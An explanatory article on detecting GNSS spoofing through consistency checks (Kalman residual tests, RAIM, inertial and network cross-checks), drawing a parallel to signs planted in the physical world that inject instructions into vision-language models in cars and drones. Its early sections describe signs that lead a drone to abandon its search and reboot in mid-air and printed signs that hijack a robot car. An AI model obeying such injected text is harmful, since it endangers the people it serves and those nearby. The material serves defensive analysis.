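# Checking sources against each other to detect injected instructions in multimodal agents

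## Spoofed positions, planted signs and the agents that read them

Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from radio signals that an attacker can imitate. Navigation engineers have worried about this for more than two decades, and one of their main defenses is to compare the reported position with sources the attacker does not control, such as motion sensors and maps. Multimodal agents, which are AI systems that take in more than one kind of input (such as images and text) and act on what they conclude, have a similar weakness because they can read words that an attacker has put in front of their cameras. Research on false written commands in the physical world is only a year or two old.

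False positions appeared in the tracking data of the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in May 2025. Persistent reports from its transponder placed it in one small area, while others placed it further south. The shipping news site gCaptain attributed the stray reports to likely satellite interference rather than movement of the ship. It also cited figures from the maritime data firm Windward showing that false "jumps" in ships' positions grew from an average of 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025. Jumps of that size are easy to detect because no ship can travel that far so quickly. An error of a few hundred metres is harder to notice and is still enough to put a ship on a reef. The problem is also widespread. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American advocacy group,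 covers a Georgia Tech study that located 22 places where counterfeit signals cluster.

The other case has so far occurred only in research. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical scene in which a police officer asks a drone to find a getaway car, and someone on the ground holds up a sign with different orders. If the drone's model takes the sign as an instruction, the drone may give up the search and reboot in mid-air, which would make it fall. The risk has some experimental support. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that printed signs overrode the navigation of a small robotic car in a university corridor. An injected instruction is a command that someone with no authority over an agent places in its input in the hope that the agent obeys. A planted sign is an injected instruction that appears as readable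 text in the physical scene.

The ship's receiver and the drone's camera both work as designed, but the attackers give them false input without breaking into any system.

### Satellite positions and counterfeit signals

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are constellations of satellites that give a receiver its position and the time. The American GPS is the oldest in wide use; Europe runs Galileo, China runs BeiDou and Russia runs GLONASS. *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how GPS works. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so the delay is at least about 67 milliseconds.

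The receiver's own clock is far cheaper than the satellites' clocks, and an error of one millionth of a second in it would shift every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more thing to solve for. Write x for the receiver's position, sᵢ for the position of satellite i, c for the speed of light and b for the clock error. The measured distance to that satellite is then

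ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

A GPS receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. With four, GPS is typically accurate to within about five metres. The receiver computes its position from the signals' arrival times and the data they carry, so if those are false, it computes a false position with no sign that anything is wrong.

Receivers usually cannot tell a real satellite's open civilian signals from an imitation. Clausnitzer (2024), in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives three reasons: the signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, their format is a public standard, and their data is neither encrypted nor authenticated. Authentication adds a cryptographic mark that receivers can verify but only the satellite's operator can produce. Galileo now runs such a service,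 and GPS has its own protocol. However, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most autonomous vehicles on the road have older hardware that cannot process these marks.

Spoofing is sending counterfeit signals so that a receiver computes a false position. Jamming is cruder and only drowns out the real signals with noise. The FAA's definitions, reprinted in RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), distinguish the two by whether the emission mimics a satellite. Both can deny a receiver its position and time, but spoofing can also leave it with misleading information, and the effects can outlast the attack. Clausnitzer describes aircraft that left a spoofed area and regained the true signal, but some onboard systems still had not corrected themselves and crews began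 to receive false terrain warnings.

Jamming is common enough to be routine news. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair flight into Kuopio, Finland, had to break off its approach and climb because of GPS interference, then landed on time from another direction. The crew could respond sensibly because they knew something was wrong. Spoofing hides the problem, so it calls for a different kind of check.

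### Inertial sensors and stored maps

Inertial sensors measure motion without any outside signal. Accelerometers register changes in speed, and gyroscopes register how fast the vehicle turns. From a known starting point, a computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed and adds up the speeds to get the distance covered. A counterfeit satellite broadcast does not affect this calculation, but small sensor errors add up too. An accelerometer that reads too high by a constant amount a puts the position off by ½·a·t² after a time t. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, that comes to 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Adding a camera slows the drift, but Aldeen and colleagues note that such systems still build up error over long routes. Vehicles often use GNSS to correct the drift, which makes the two sources less independent.

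An HD (high-definition) map is a stored map of lanes, signs and signals, far more detailed than the map in a phone. Some automated vehicles carry one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the American robotaxi company's maps as a "prior", a statistical term for an estimate made before a new reading. The car uses the map as one more input alongside its sensors, which frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Maps do not drift, but they do go out of date, and Waymo updates its own continuously. Aldeen and colleagues cite the cost of that upkeep as a drawback of map-based checks, along with the trouble cameras have in matching a stored scene when the light, weather or season has changed.

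### How a sign reaches the same model as an order

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. In a vehicle or a drone, it usually serves as the reasoning part, interpreting scenes that faster and simpler software cannot. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision. In drones, researchers have used such models to judge the weather from onboard images, pick out a target from a verbal description, and choose an emergency landing site.

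Burbano and colleagues write the common design as a formula:

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here I is the camera image and p is the written prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. The vision encoder f_v turns the image into lists of numbers, and the tokenizer f_t does the same for the prompt. Both lie in a shared space, where similar meanings sit close together whether they came from a picture or a sentence. The language model f_l processes both to produce the answer y, which might be a description, a decision to brake or a plan for a conventional controller to carry out. If the image contains a legible sign, the model receives the meaning of its words in the same space and in much the same form as the operator's words, and nothing in the formula marks only the operator's words as instructions.

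Developers cannot make the model ignore text, because it needs to read signs to drive well. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides from Waymo, Vanhoucke shows a model that has to decide whether the car may park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at four. It answers that the car may stay for up to an hour, apparently based on the parking sign.

Security researchers had already met the same problem in chatbots and named it prompt injection. NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker lacks that access and instead alters something the system will take in later, such as a web page or a document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the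 example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. A planted sign is also indirect prompt injection, but the attacker places the instructions in the street rather than in a document.

The title of that post refers to an older attack on databases, in which text entered in a web form runs as a command. Programmers largely solved it because databases can keep commands and data separate. David C argues that language models may have no equivalent cure, because they process everything as text and predict what comes next, without an inherent distinction between data and instructions. Training a model to give priority to its operator helps, but doesn't change how the underlying technology works. He recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, whatever the model concludes. Comparing a sign with a map could be a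 safeguard of this type if something other than the language model makes the comparison.

Models do not always obey the text they read. In one of Burbano and colleagues' driving scenes, the model stopped for pedestrians who were crossing, despite a sign in view with an instruction to keep going.

### Where these models drive in late 2026

Vision-language models have moved from research into cars that people ride in, though the models seldom drive by themselves. Waymo's work is the best documented. Waymo (2024) introduced EMMA, a model built on Google's Gemini that planned a path directly from sensor data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that EMMA was a research prototype and was not ready for commercial use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different design for the commercial fleet.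 One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, the Driving VLM, was trained with Gemini and handles rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, a system using geometry alone would drive past, but the VLM can signal the car to turn around.

By August 2026 Waymo was describing the output of these models as "hints" to the driving system. It wrote that they were too slow for real-time control and that their spatial awareness was not good enough on its own. The full-sized models do not run in the car. Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour, and separate software checks every path the smaller models propose against physical limits and traffic law. Those checks would catch a path that leads into a collision, but they might not catch a needless stop or a wrong turn, since both can be legal. Waymo does not specify in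 either post how much of the larger models' tendency to act on written instructions the smaller ones keep, which would be the most useful thing to know in judging the risk from a planted sign.

In China, Li Auto sells private buyers cars with vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to output driving actions as well as text. Li Auto told investors that its i8 and i6 cars come with one as standard, and Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reports that version 2.0 began rolling out to nearly one million users. These are driver-assistance systems, with a person at the wheel. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies other developers with its Alpamayo models, which take camera video and written navigation commands and return a path and a written explanation. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) states that these models run in data centres,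 as teachers for the smaller models that go into cars.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, are much further from being able to drive on roads. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four of them control of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, at little more than jogging pace and with a safety driver aboard. Only one finished, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its second attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its best run, and the other two never passed the first corner. The car kept moving while the models computed their next commands, so some commands were based on an outdated view. Nobody had published a test of this kind a year earlier.

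Published work on drones mostly covers research prototypes, many of them in simulation. In the planted-sign experiments, Burbano and colleagues likewise tested research agents and a small robotic car, but none of the commercial systems described above.

### From positions to commands

A consistency check compares what one source reports with what the system would expect from other sources, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Pilots do this by eye, and the FAA tells them in its guide to watch for disagreements between positions, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. Murphy (2026), in slides from Boeing, reports that some aircraft systems validate GNSS information little or not at all, and that many functions take the date and time from it without any cross-check.

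A method that tests positions may be harder to apply to commands, although a car seems to have the information it would need. An HD map shows which signs to expect on a given street, and the car's sensors can detect whether the traffic around it behaves as though a new sign were real. But a vehicle can be in only one place, so a reported position is either close to the truth or wrong, whereas a stop sign that appears on no map may have been planted by an attacker or put up that morning by a road crew.

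## How a navigation system turns disagreement into an alarm

Working sensors still disagree a little because each has its own errors. A consistency check first has to calculate how much the sources should disagree when nothing is wrong, so that it can separate ordinary disagreement from the kind that points to a fault or an attack.

Automated vehicles usually do this calculation with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) surveyed two years of papers from leading robotics conferences and found Kalman filters in 14 of the 18 designs that located a vehicle by combining several sensors.

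### Prediction, residual and score

The filter keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's position, velocity and orientation (together, its state) and of how uncertain that estimate is. Each cycle begins with a prediction, in which the filter moves the last estimate forward using what the inertial sensors have measured since:

xₖ = F·x̂ₖ₋₁

Pₖ = F·P̂ₖ₋₁·Fᵀ + Q

Here x̂ₖ₋₁ is the estimate at the end of the previous cycle and xₖ is the prediction for this one. The matrix F carries the state forward in time and includes the measured acceleration and rotation. Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. P̂ₖ₋₁ and Pₖ hold the variances of the estimate and the prediction (a variance is the square of the typical error). Q is the uncertainty that each step of motion adds, so Pₖ grows until the filter gets an outside reading.

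Then a reading zₖ arrives, for example a position from the GNSS receiver. The filter subtracts the prediction from it to get the residual rₖ, works out how large that residual should typically be, and scores it:

rₖ = zₖ − H·xₖ

Sₖ = H·Pₖ·Hᵀ + Rₖ

χₖ² = rₖᵀ·Sₖ⁻¹·rₖ

H picks out the part of the state that this sensor measures, and Rₖ is the variance of the reading. Sₖ, the expected variance of the residual, adds the uncertainty in the prediction to the uncertainty in the reading, because either could be off. The score χₖ² (chi-squared) is the squared residual divided by Sₖ. Because Sₖ can be a matrix, the formula writes this division as multiplication by the inverse, Sₖ⁻¹. Shen and colleagues describe this as one of the most widely used tests for outliers in Kalman filters, usually with a threshold of 3.841. When a reading scores above the threshold, the filter either discards it or uses only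 part of it.

A reading that passes goes into the new estimate:

Kₖ = Pₖ·Hᵀ·Sₖ⁻¹

x̂ₖ = xₖ + Kₖ·rₖ

P̂ₖ = Pₖ − Kₖ·H·Pₖ

Kₖ is the Kalman gain, which sets how much of the residual the filter adds to its prediction.

A car on a straight road gives a one-dimensional example, in which the filter estimates only the car's distance along the road. The prediction has a typical error of 0.3 metres and the GNSS reading a typical error of 0.4 metres, so the variance of the residual is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 square metres. If the receiver places the car 0.9 metres ahead of the prediction, the score is 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.24, and the reading passes. A gap of 1.1 metres gives a score of 1.21 / 0.25 = 4.84, and the reading fails. The largest gap that passes is 0.98 metres. For the reading that passed, the gain is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so the filter moves its estimate 0.32 metres towards the reading, and the typical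 error of the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.24 metres.

The same 1.1-metre gap can pass the test at another time. Suppose the car has just left a tunnel, where it had no satellite signal, and the typical error of its prediction has grown to 1.2 metres. The variance is now 1.6 square metres and the score only 0.76. The filter would accept a gap of up to 2.5 metres, and with a gain of 0.9 it would move its estimate almost all the way to the reading. This is right for a genuine signal, because the drift from the tunnel needs correcting, but it also makes the test most lenient when a false reading would have the most influence.

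### Choosing the threshold

The figure of 3.841 comes from the statistics of a single measured quantity. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of genuine readings score below it and 5% above. A system that tests ten readings a second would then reject a genuine one about every two seconds. This does little harm if the filter only skips the reading, because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later, but a warning that went off that often would be useless to a driver or pilot.

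Designers can raise the threshold, but then more false readings pass. The table shows this trade-off for the car on the open road when a fault or an attack shifts the satellite position by one metre.

| Genuine readings rejected | Threshold | Smallest gap rejected | Time between false alarms at ten tests a second | Chance that one test misses the 1 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.841 | 0.98 m | 2 seconds | 48% |
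| 0.1% | 10.83 | 1.65 m | 100 seconds | 90% |
| One in a million | 23.9 | 2.45 m | 28 hours | 99.8% |

Testing several readings together eases this trade-off. Suppose a fault adds half a metre to every residual. Testing a single reading at the one-in-a-million threshold would detect the fault about once in 20,000 attempts. The system can instead add up the scores of 100 readings, which takes ten seconds. Genuine readings give an average total of 100, and the one-in-a-million threshold for the total is about 182. Faulty readings give an average total of 200, and their total crosses the threshold roughly three times in four. Adding up scores makes a small, persistent error much easier to detect, but it delays the alarm by seconds.

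These figures apply when the errors follow a bell curve and each is unrelated to the one before. Neither is true on city streets, where buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others. A reflected signal arrives late and makes the satellite seem further away, often for several readings in a row. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, warn that a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms from these reflections could also let dangerous spoofing through. They consider it impractical to calculate the right threshold for each street, because that would require an accurate, current 3D model of the city, including building materials.

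### Comparing the satellites with one another

Aircraft receivers also have a check that needs no motion sensor. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) compares the satellites' signals with one another. Engineers developed it to catch failing satellites, because ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad transmission.

With only four satellites, the minimum for a position, a receiver can normally find a position that fits the measured distances exactly even if one of them is wrong, so the error shifts the position without being detected. A fifth satellite provides one more measurement than the receiver needs. The receiver finds the position that best fits all five distances, calculates what each distance should be from there, and subtracts it from the measured one. If one measurement is far off, no position fits all five well, and these differences, called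 residuals, are large. The receiver squares each residual, divides it by its variance, adds up the results and compares the total with a chi-squared threshold, much as the Kalman filter does.

A receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to also exclude the faulty satellite, according to an FAA briefing (2009). The sixth is necessary because signals from any four satellites will fit some position exactly. A receiver with five can leave out each satellite in turn, but the remaining four will always agree, so it cannot identify the faulty one. With six, the remaining five agree only when the faulty satellite is left out. A barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, can replace one satellite in either case.

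The tolerance depends on the phase of flight. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of its manual for pilots, gives a sensitivity of five nautical miles to either side for an aircraft en route and one nautical mile within about 30 nautical miles of the airport. The tolerance tightens again on the final approach. An error that would raise an alarm near the runway can therefore go unnoticed at cruising height, where it matters less.

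RAIM cannot detect false signals that agree with one another. If all of them correspond to the same false position x′ and the same clock error b′, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = |x′ − sᵢ| + c·b′

for every satellite i. This is the receiver's ordinary equation with x′ in place of the true position. One position fits all the distances, the residuals are no larger than normal noise, and there is no alarm. Extra satellites make no difference if their signals are false too. Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, call RAIM a rudimentary defence, good against an attacker who makes no attempt at consistency. A US government report had warned in 2001 that a subtler attack might get past it. Psiaki and Humphreys write that the field paid little attention until researchers built such a system and tested it successfully on a commercial receiver.

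Real spoofing is often less consistent than this. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) describes the signals that reach an aircraft as a messy mixture of real and spoofed ones, and a mixture gives RAIM a better chance of detecting the spoofing. The FAA's rules rely a good deal on RAIM. Pilots who fly on instruments with basic GPS must carry another means of navigation, but the manual does not require them to monitor it actively while RAIM is available. This is reasonable protection against a broken satellite, but RAIM can remain available and raise no alarm when the false signals are consistent with each other. A pilot who did only what this rule requires would then have no reason to look at the other instruments. The agency's newer guidance on interference does tell pilots to compare GPS with those instruments.

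### Adding up small disagreements

Inertial sensors can expose a consistent set of false signals, but the basic Kalman filter makes poor use of them. In the car example, the filter accepted a reading 0.9 metres ahead of its prediction and moved its estimate 36% of the way towards it. If the next readings contain the same error and the gain stays the same, the expected residual falls to 0.58 metres, then 0.37, and is below 0.1 after five readings. Within half a second, the filter has absorbed most of the false offset, leaving little residual to reveal it.

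Broumandan and Lachapelle (2018), in *Spoofing Detection Using GNSS/INS/Odometer Coupling for Vehicular Navigation*, identify a further problem in systems that use GNSS to correct inertial drift. The corrections come several times a second, and over such a short interval a false position may barely differ from the one the vehicle's real motion would give. The false reading then passes the test and is used in the correction. Repeated corrections gradually pull the estimates from the sensors that should expose the attack toward the false position.

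They propose running a second calculation alongside the filter. It works out the vehicle's path from a gyroscope, two accelerometers and the odometer, and for a set period it takes no corrections from GNSS. The system compares the two positions throughout that period:

DS = ‖p(GNSS) − p(inertial and odometer)‖

The detection statistic, DS, is the distance between the two positions p. If DS stays below the threshold until the end of the period, the system accepts the satellite positions, uses them to remove the accumulated inertial error, and starts again. The period has to be long enough for a slow attack to show, but short enough that ordinary drift doesn't look like an attack. Broumandan and Lachapelle set the threshold from the false-alarm rate the designer is willing to accept. The odometer allows a longer period because it measures speed directly, so errors add up in one fewer step.

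A different approach keeps the filter as it is and adds up its scores, so that disagreements too small to matter individually still count. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, designed a monitor of this kind for aircraft on their final approach. It sums the chi-squared scores from the first reading to the current one:

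qₖ = r₁ᵀ·S₁⁻¹·r₁ + r₂ᵀ·S₂⁻¹·r₂ + … + rₖᵀ·Sₖ⁻¹·rₖ

The alarm sounds when qₖ exceeds a threshold Tₖ², which rises as the number of readings grows. The mathematics is similar to RAIM's, but the redundant information comes from the inertial sensors instead of a fifth satellite, so the monitor still works when every satellite signal is false.

The check depends on movements that an outsider cannot follow exactly. Gusts push an aircraft about, and its inertial sensors register each movement at once. To make a false signal match, the attacker has to measure the same movements from a distance, and any error shows up in the residuals. The autopilot makes the attack harder still, because when it responds to a false altitude by climbing or descending, the inertial sensors measure that manoeuvre too.

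Tanıl and colleagues simulated a Boeing 747 on approach and set the false-alarm probability at one in a million. They calculated the integrity risk, which they define as the probability that the altitude error exceeds 10 metres and no alarm sounds. They assumed an attacker who knew the error characteristics of the aircraft's navigation system and chose the false signals that were hardest to detect. When the attacker also knew the aircraft's position perfectly, the risk over a 140-second approach was about six in a million, thousands of times the strictest aviation requirement of one in a billion. The risk rose with longer attacks, because slower changes are harder to tell from inertial drift. But once the attacker's measurement of the altitude had a typical error of more than 4 millimetres, the risk stayed below one in a billion.

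The monitor can detect an attacker's tracking error of only four millimetres because it uses the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which a receiver can measure to within millimetres, and because it sums the errors over hundreds of readings. Tanıl and colleagues consider such tracking accuracy unrealistic for any existing combination of laser, radar and cameras, which seems right for a moving airliner. The one-in-a-billion figure is less secure because it comes from simulation alone, with high-grade inertial sensors and at most 20 random samples of the attacker's measurement error in each case. The threshold is also set as if successive totals were unrelated, although each contains all the earlier scores. The result does not cover an attack already under way when the monitor starts.

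Cars need faster detection than this. Clements and colleagues cite an earlier monitor that took 15 seconds to detect a false position drifting at five metres a second, by which time the position would be 75 metres off. Another, designed for road vehicles with cheap sensors, took three minutes. Both monitors compared positions, whereas Clements and colleagues compare radio phases and use bumps in the road the way Tanıl and colleagues use wind. When a wheel hits a bump, the antenna on the roof rises by a few centimetres. The inertial sensor and a genuine satellite signal both register this movement, which an attacker has no practical way to predict.

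The receiver can measure what fraction of a wavelength separates it from a satellite, but it must work out the number of whole wavelengths. The system chooses the whole numbers that fit best and keeps the remaining misfit as its residual. It sums this misfit over the last ten measurements, or two seconds. A wrong whole number can hide a large error, so the sums do not quite follow the chi-squared distribution, and Clements and colleagues took their thresholds from real driving instead. They recorded data in Austin, Texas, with no spoofing present, and set one threshold at the largest sum on moderately built-up streets and the other at the largest sum among tall buildings.

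They then inserted three simulated attacks into the data from a moderately built-up street, as the car pulled away from a traffic light. After ten seconds, the largest attack had shifted the car's apparent position by two metres and the smallest by only half a metre. At the lower threshold, the system detected all three within a second with an industrial-grade inertial sensor, and within two seconds with a consumer-grade one. At the threshold for tall buildings, the industrial sensor would have missed the smallest attack, and the consumer sensor would have detected only the largest. The consumer-grade sensor does worse because its uncertainty is larger, which increases Sₖ in the Kalman formula and gives the same disagreement a lower score.

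The test raised no false alarms on this data, but that follows from how Clements and colleagues chose the thresholds, so it is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate in another city. The method also needs a second receiver nearby that the attack does not reach, and a type of navigation software that no commercial passenger car had at the time. Still, it detects attacks far faster than monitors that compare positions, and some of the results come from real streets. The results also suggest that the threshold should depend on the kind of street the car is on, which Clements and colleagues list as future work.

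### After the alarm

The mildest response is to drop the conflicting reading and continue, as the Kalman filter does with an outlier and RAIM does with a faulty satellite. This works as long as most of the readings are sound. When a monitor finds that the satellite position as a whole disagrees with the vehicle's motion, there is no good satellite to keep, so the system has to navigate without GNSS.

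An aircraft can then continue on its inertial sensors, but Murphy recommends this only for outages of limited duration. According to the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, the drift in an aircraft's inertial unit compounds over several hours. If the unit uses GPS to correct the drift, false signals may also have affected it before the alarm. Ground beacons are a more lasting alternative. The FAA requires commercial operators who fly on instruments to keep a means of navigation other than GPS, such as beacons or an inertial unit. It makes an exception for flights more than 50 nautical miles offshore, where it considers interference unlikely and accepts two GPS-based systems as independent of each other.

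Crews do much of the checking in today's cockpits. According to Murphy's slides, some aircraft systems compare GNSS with other sensors, but their designers had signal failures in mind, and nobody has quantified how well these systems detect spoofing. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, states that no specific alert tells a crew whether they are experiencing jamming or spoofing. It advises crews to monitor their position with aids that do not use GNSS, watch the navigation system's estimate of its uncertainty, and compare GNSS time with another clock. According to AVweb, the FAA's guide also favours approaches that use ground-based equipment.

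IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, recommends that crews check their location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. They can then switch to beacons or inertial navigation, or ask the controller to direct them by radar. The controller's radar is a valuable reference because it locates the aircraft from outside, but only if it does not depend on the aircraft's own position reports. Those reports normally come from GNSS and would repeat the false position.

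In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. Boeing monitored 886 aircraft, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025, and recorded GPS trouble on about 30% of flights. Most of those flights lost the signal, and 19% had position errors. Murphy reports that receivers recovered before landing in 88% of cases of position error, but in only 77% of cases where the date or time was wrong. The end of an attack can also set off an alarm. In the Austin experiment, the disagreement rose sharply when the true signal returned, because the filter had by then adopted the false one.

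The FAA's guide, as summarised by RNTF, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference on pilots. Responding to a false alert can also be dangerous. EASA describes false terrain warnings that led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, and notes that these warnings take priority over alerts about nearby aircraft. Frequent false alarms therefore reduce safety as well as convenience, which is a strong reason for the very low false-alarm rates that aviation engineers design for.

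A car has much less time to respond. Clements and colleagues cite a requirement that an automated vehicle's estimate of its sideways position be accurate to within 20 centimetres on motorways and 10 on local streets. The accelerometer in the earlier example, with a constant error of a thousandth of gravity, would put the estimate off by 20 centimetres in about six seconds. Without GNSS, the car must either get its position almost at once from its other sensors, for instance by matching laser scans to a stored map, or stop.

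## What makes a second source independent

A second source can expose a false satellite position only if it does not contain the same error. Two sources are independent when their errors have no common cause and one attacker cannot easily falsify both. The subtraction that produces the residual shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a car is at position x along a road, GNSS and the second source share an error c, and each also has a small error of its own, e₁ or e₂:

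GNSS: z₁ = x + c + e₁

Second source: z₂ = x + c + e₂

Residual: z₁ − z₂ = e₁ − e₂

If both sources contain the same error c, it cancels when the check compares them, so the result is the same whether c is zero or a hundred metres. This holds whether c comes from an ordinary fault or from an attacker who shifts both sources by the same amount.

Some pairs of sources meet only one of the conditions. GPS and Galileo have separate operators and satellites, so a faulty satellite clock in one does not affect the other. But a receiver picks up both through the same antenna, and Liu and Papadimitratos (*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, 2025) deceived phones in a controlled test by sending false signals for both at once. An attacker would need different methods to deceive cameras and laser scanners, but Clements and colleagues note that heavy rain, dense fog or a snowy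 whiteout can stop a car from using them to find its place on a stored map.

Independence also depends on what the system is checking. A camera is a good reference for a position from satellite navigation, because a counterfeit radio signal does not change the image, but a poor one for a sign, because whoever planted the sign chose what appears in the image.

### What each source can contradict

The table compares the main sources that a vehicle or phone might have. The laser figures are accuracy requirements for automated cars, which Clements and colleagues say this method can meet. The figure for network positions comes from a field test in *Guardian*.

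| Source | What it can contradict | Precision | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | A change of speed or direction that did not happen | Millimetres over a fifth of a second, metres after a minute | A correct starting position, speed and orientation |
| Wheel speed | A false distance travelled | Drifts, but more slowly than inertial sensors | Tyre size and grip |
| Wi-Fi and cellular positions | A position in the wrong part of town | Mostly within 200 m | A database of transmitter positions |
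| Laser scans matched to an HD map | A position in the wrong lane | 10–20 cm sideways | Clear air and a current map |
| Camera images | A turn or a stop that did not happen | Drifts over long routes | Light, weather, visible detail and calibration |
| Road map | A position off the road | About the width of the road | A current survey |

Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction-based GNSS spoofing attack detection for autonomous vehicles*, used a car's own speed, steering angle and forward acceleration to check its GNSS readings. They trained a small neural network on recorded motorway driving in California to predict from these measurements how far the car would travel before the next reading. The threshold for detecting an attack combines the receiver's usual error with the network's largest prediction error.

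The receiver in those recordings was accurate to about 2.5 metres, or 1.5 after extra processing. A car at motorway speed covers 2.7 metres between readings a tenth of a second apart. A threshold of that size can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow drift could stay below it. The check compares only distances, so a false path of the right length would pass even if it led in the wrong direction. It also assumes that the current GNSS reading is genuine, so it can detect the start of an attack more easily than one already under way.

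### Inertial estimates that carry old GNSS errors

Inertial sensors seem to meet both conditions, but a position estimate also needs a starting point, and that usually comes from GNSS. The error in the estimate after a time t is

error = p₀ + v₀·t + ½·a·t²

where p₀ and v₀ are the errors in the starting position and speed, and a is the accelerometer's constant error. Suppose false signals have already shifted the speed estimate by half a metre per second when the system stops using GNSS. After a minute, this alone puts the position off by 30 metres, even with a perfect accelerometer.

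False signals can also affect the last term. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for phones whose Kalman filter estimates the constant errors of the accelerometer and gyroscope along with the position. The filter estimates those errors partly from GNSS, so false GNSS readings can make the sensor corrections wrong.

An inertial estimate is independent only of the GNSS readings that came after its last correction, so Broumandan and Lachapelle withhold corrections for a set period. Argo and colleagues judge that phone sensors drift little enough to be useful for a few seconds. In the most thorough phone study they found, the residuals of three phones reliably crossed the threshold under strong spoofing. But the residuals also rose when signals were weak or reflected, which made it hard to keep false alarms low.

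### Positions from Wi-Fi and cellular networks

A phone can also estimate its position from Wi-Fi access points and cellular base stations. Radio signals weaken with distance, so their strength gives a rough distance to each transmitter, and three or more distances give a position. *Probabilistic Detection of GNSS Spoofing using Opportunistic Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2023) uses "opportunistic" for information like this, which happens to be available on the device. Network positions have large errors that don't build up over time, while inertial estimates are smooth but drift, so each can compensate for the other's weakness.

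Their detector works on the last 20 seconds of data. For each source of positions, it fits a smooth curve through the recent points, giving the newest ones the most weight. The motion sensors rule out curves that the vehicle could not have followed. The detector then uses the remaining scatter to estimate how uncertain each source is, and combines the sources:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

μ = σ²·(μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂² + …)

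Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the position and typical error from one source, μ₂ and σ₂ are those from another, and μ and σ are the combined result. If the current GNSS position is too improbable given that result, the detector raises an alarm and excludes the reading from later calculations. A false reading that raises no alarm still affects those calculations, so the method reduces the problem of old GNSS errors but doesn't eliminate it.

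Weighting sources by precision makes sense when their errors are accidental, but it can help an attacker. If GNSS has a typical error of 5 metres and the network position one of 100 metres, weighting by inverse variance gives GNSS 400 times the weight. *Guardian* reports this kind of failure in Google's location service for Android phones, which combines several sources. The service favoured GNSS for its apparent precision even when the signal was false and the network position disagreed. A second source therefore gives little protection if the system only blends the two and does not act on their disagreement.

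The 2023 study tested the detector on recorded city drives, with simulated attacks and simulated network signals. The detector caught 93–97% of false positions that were five to ten metres off when it used only network positions, and at most 70% when it used only motion sensors. Adding motion sensors to the network positions improved the result by only about 1.5%.

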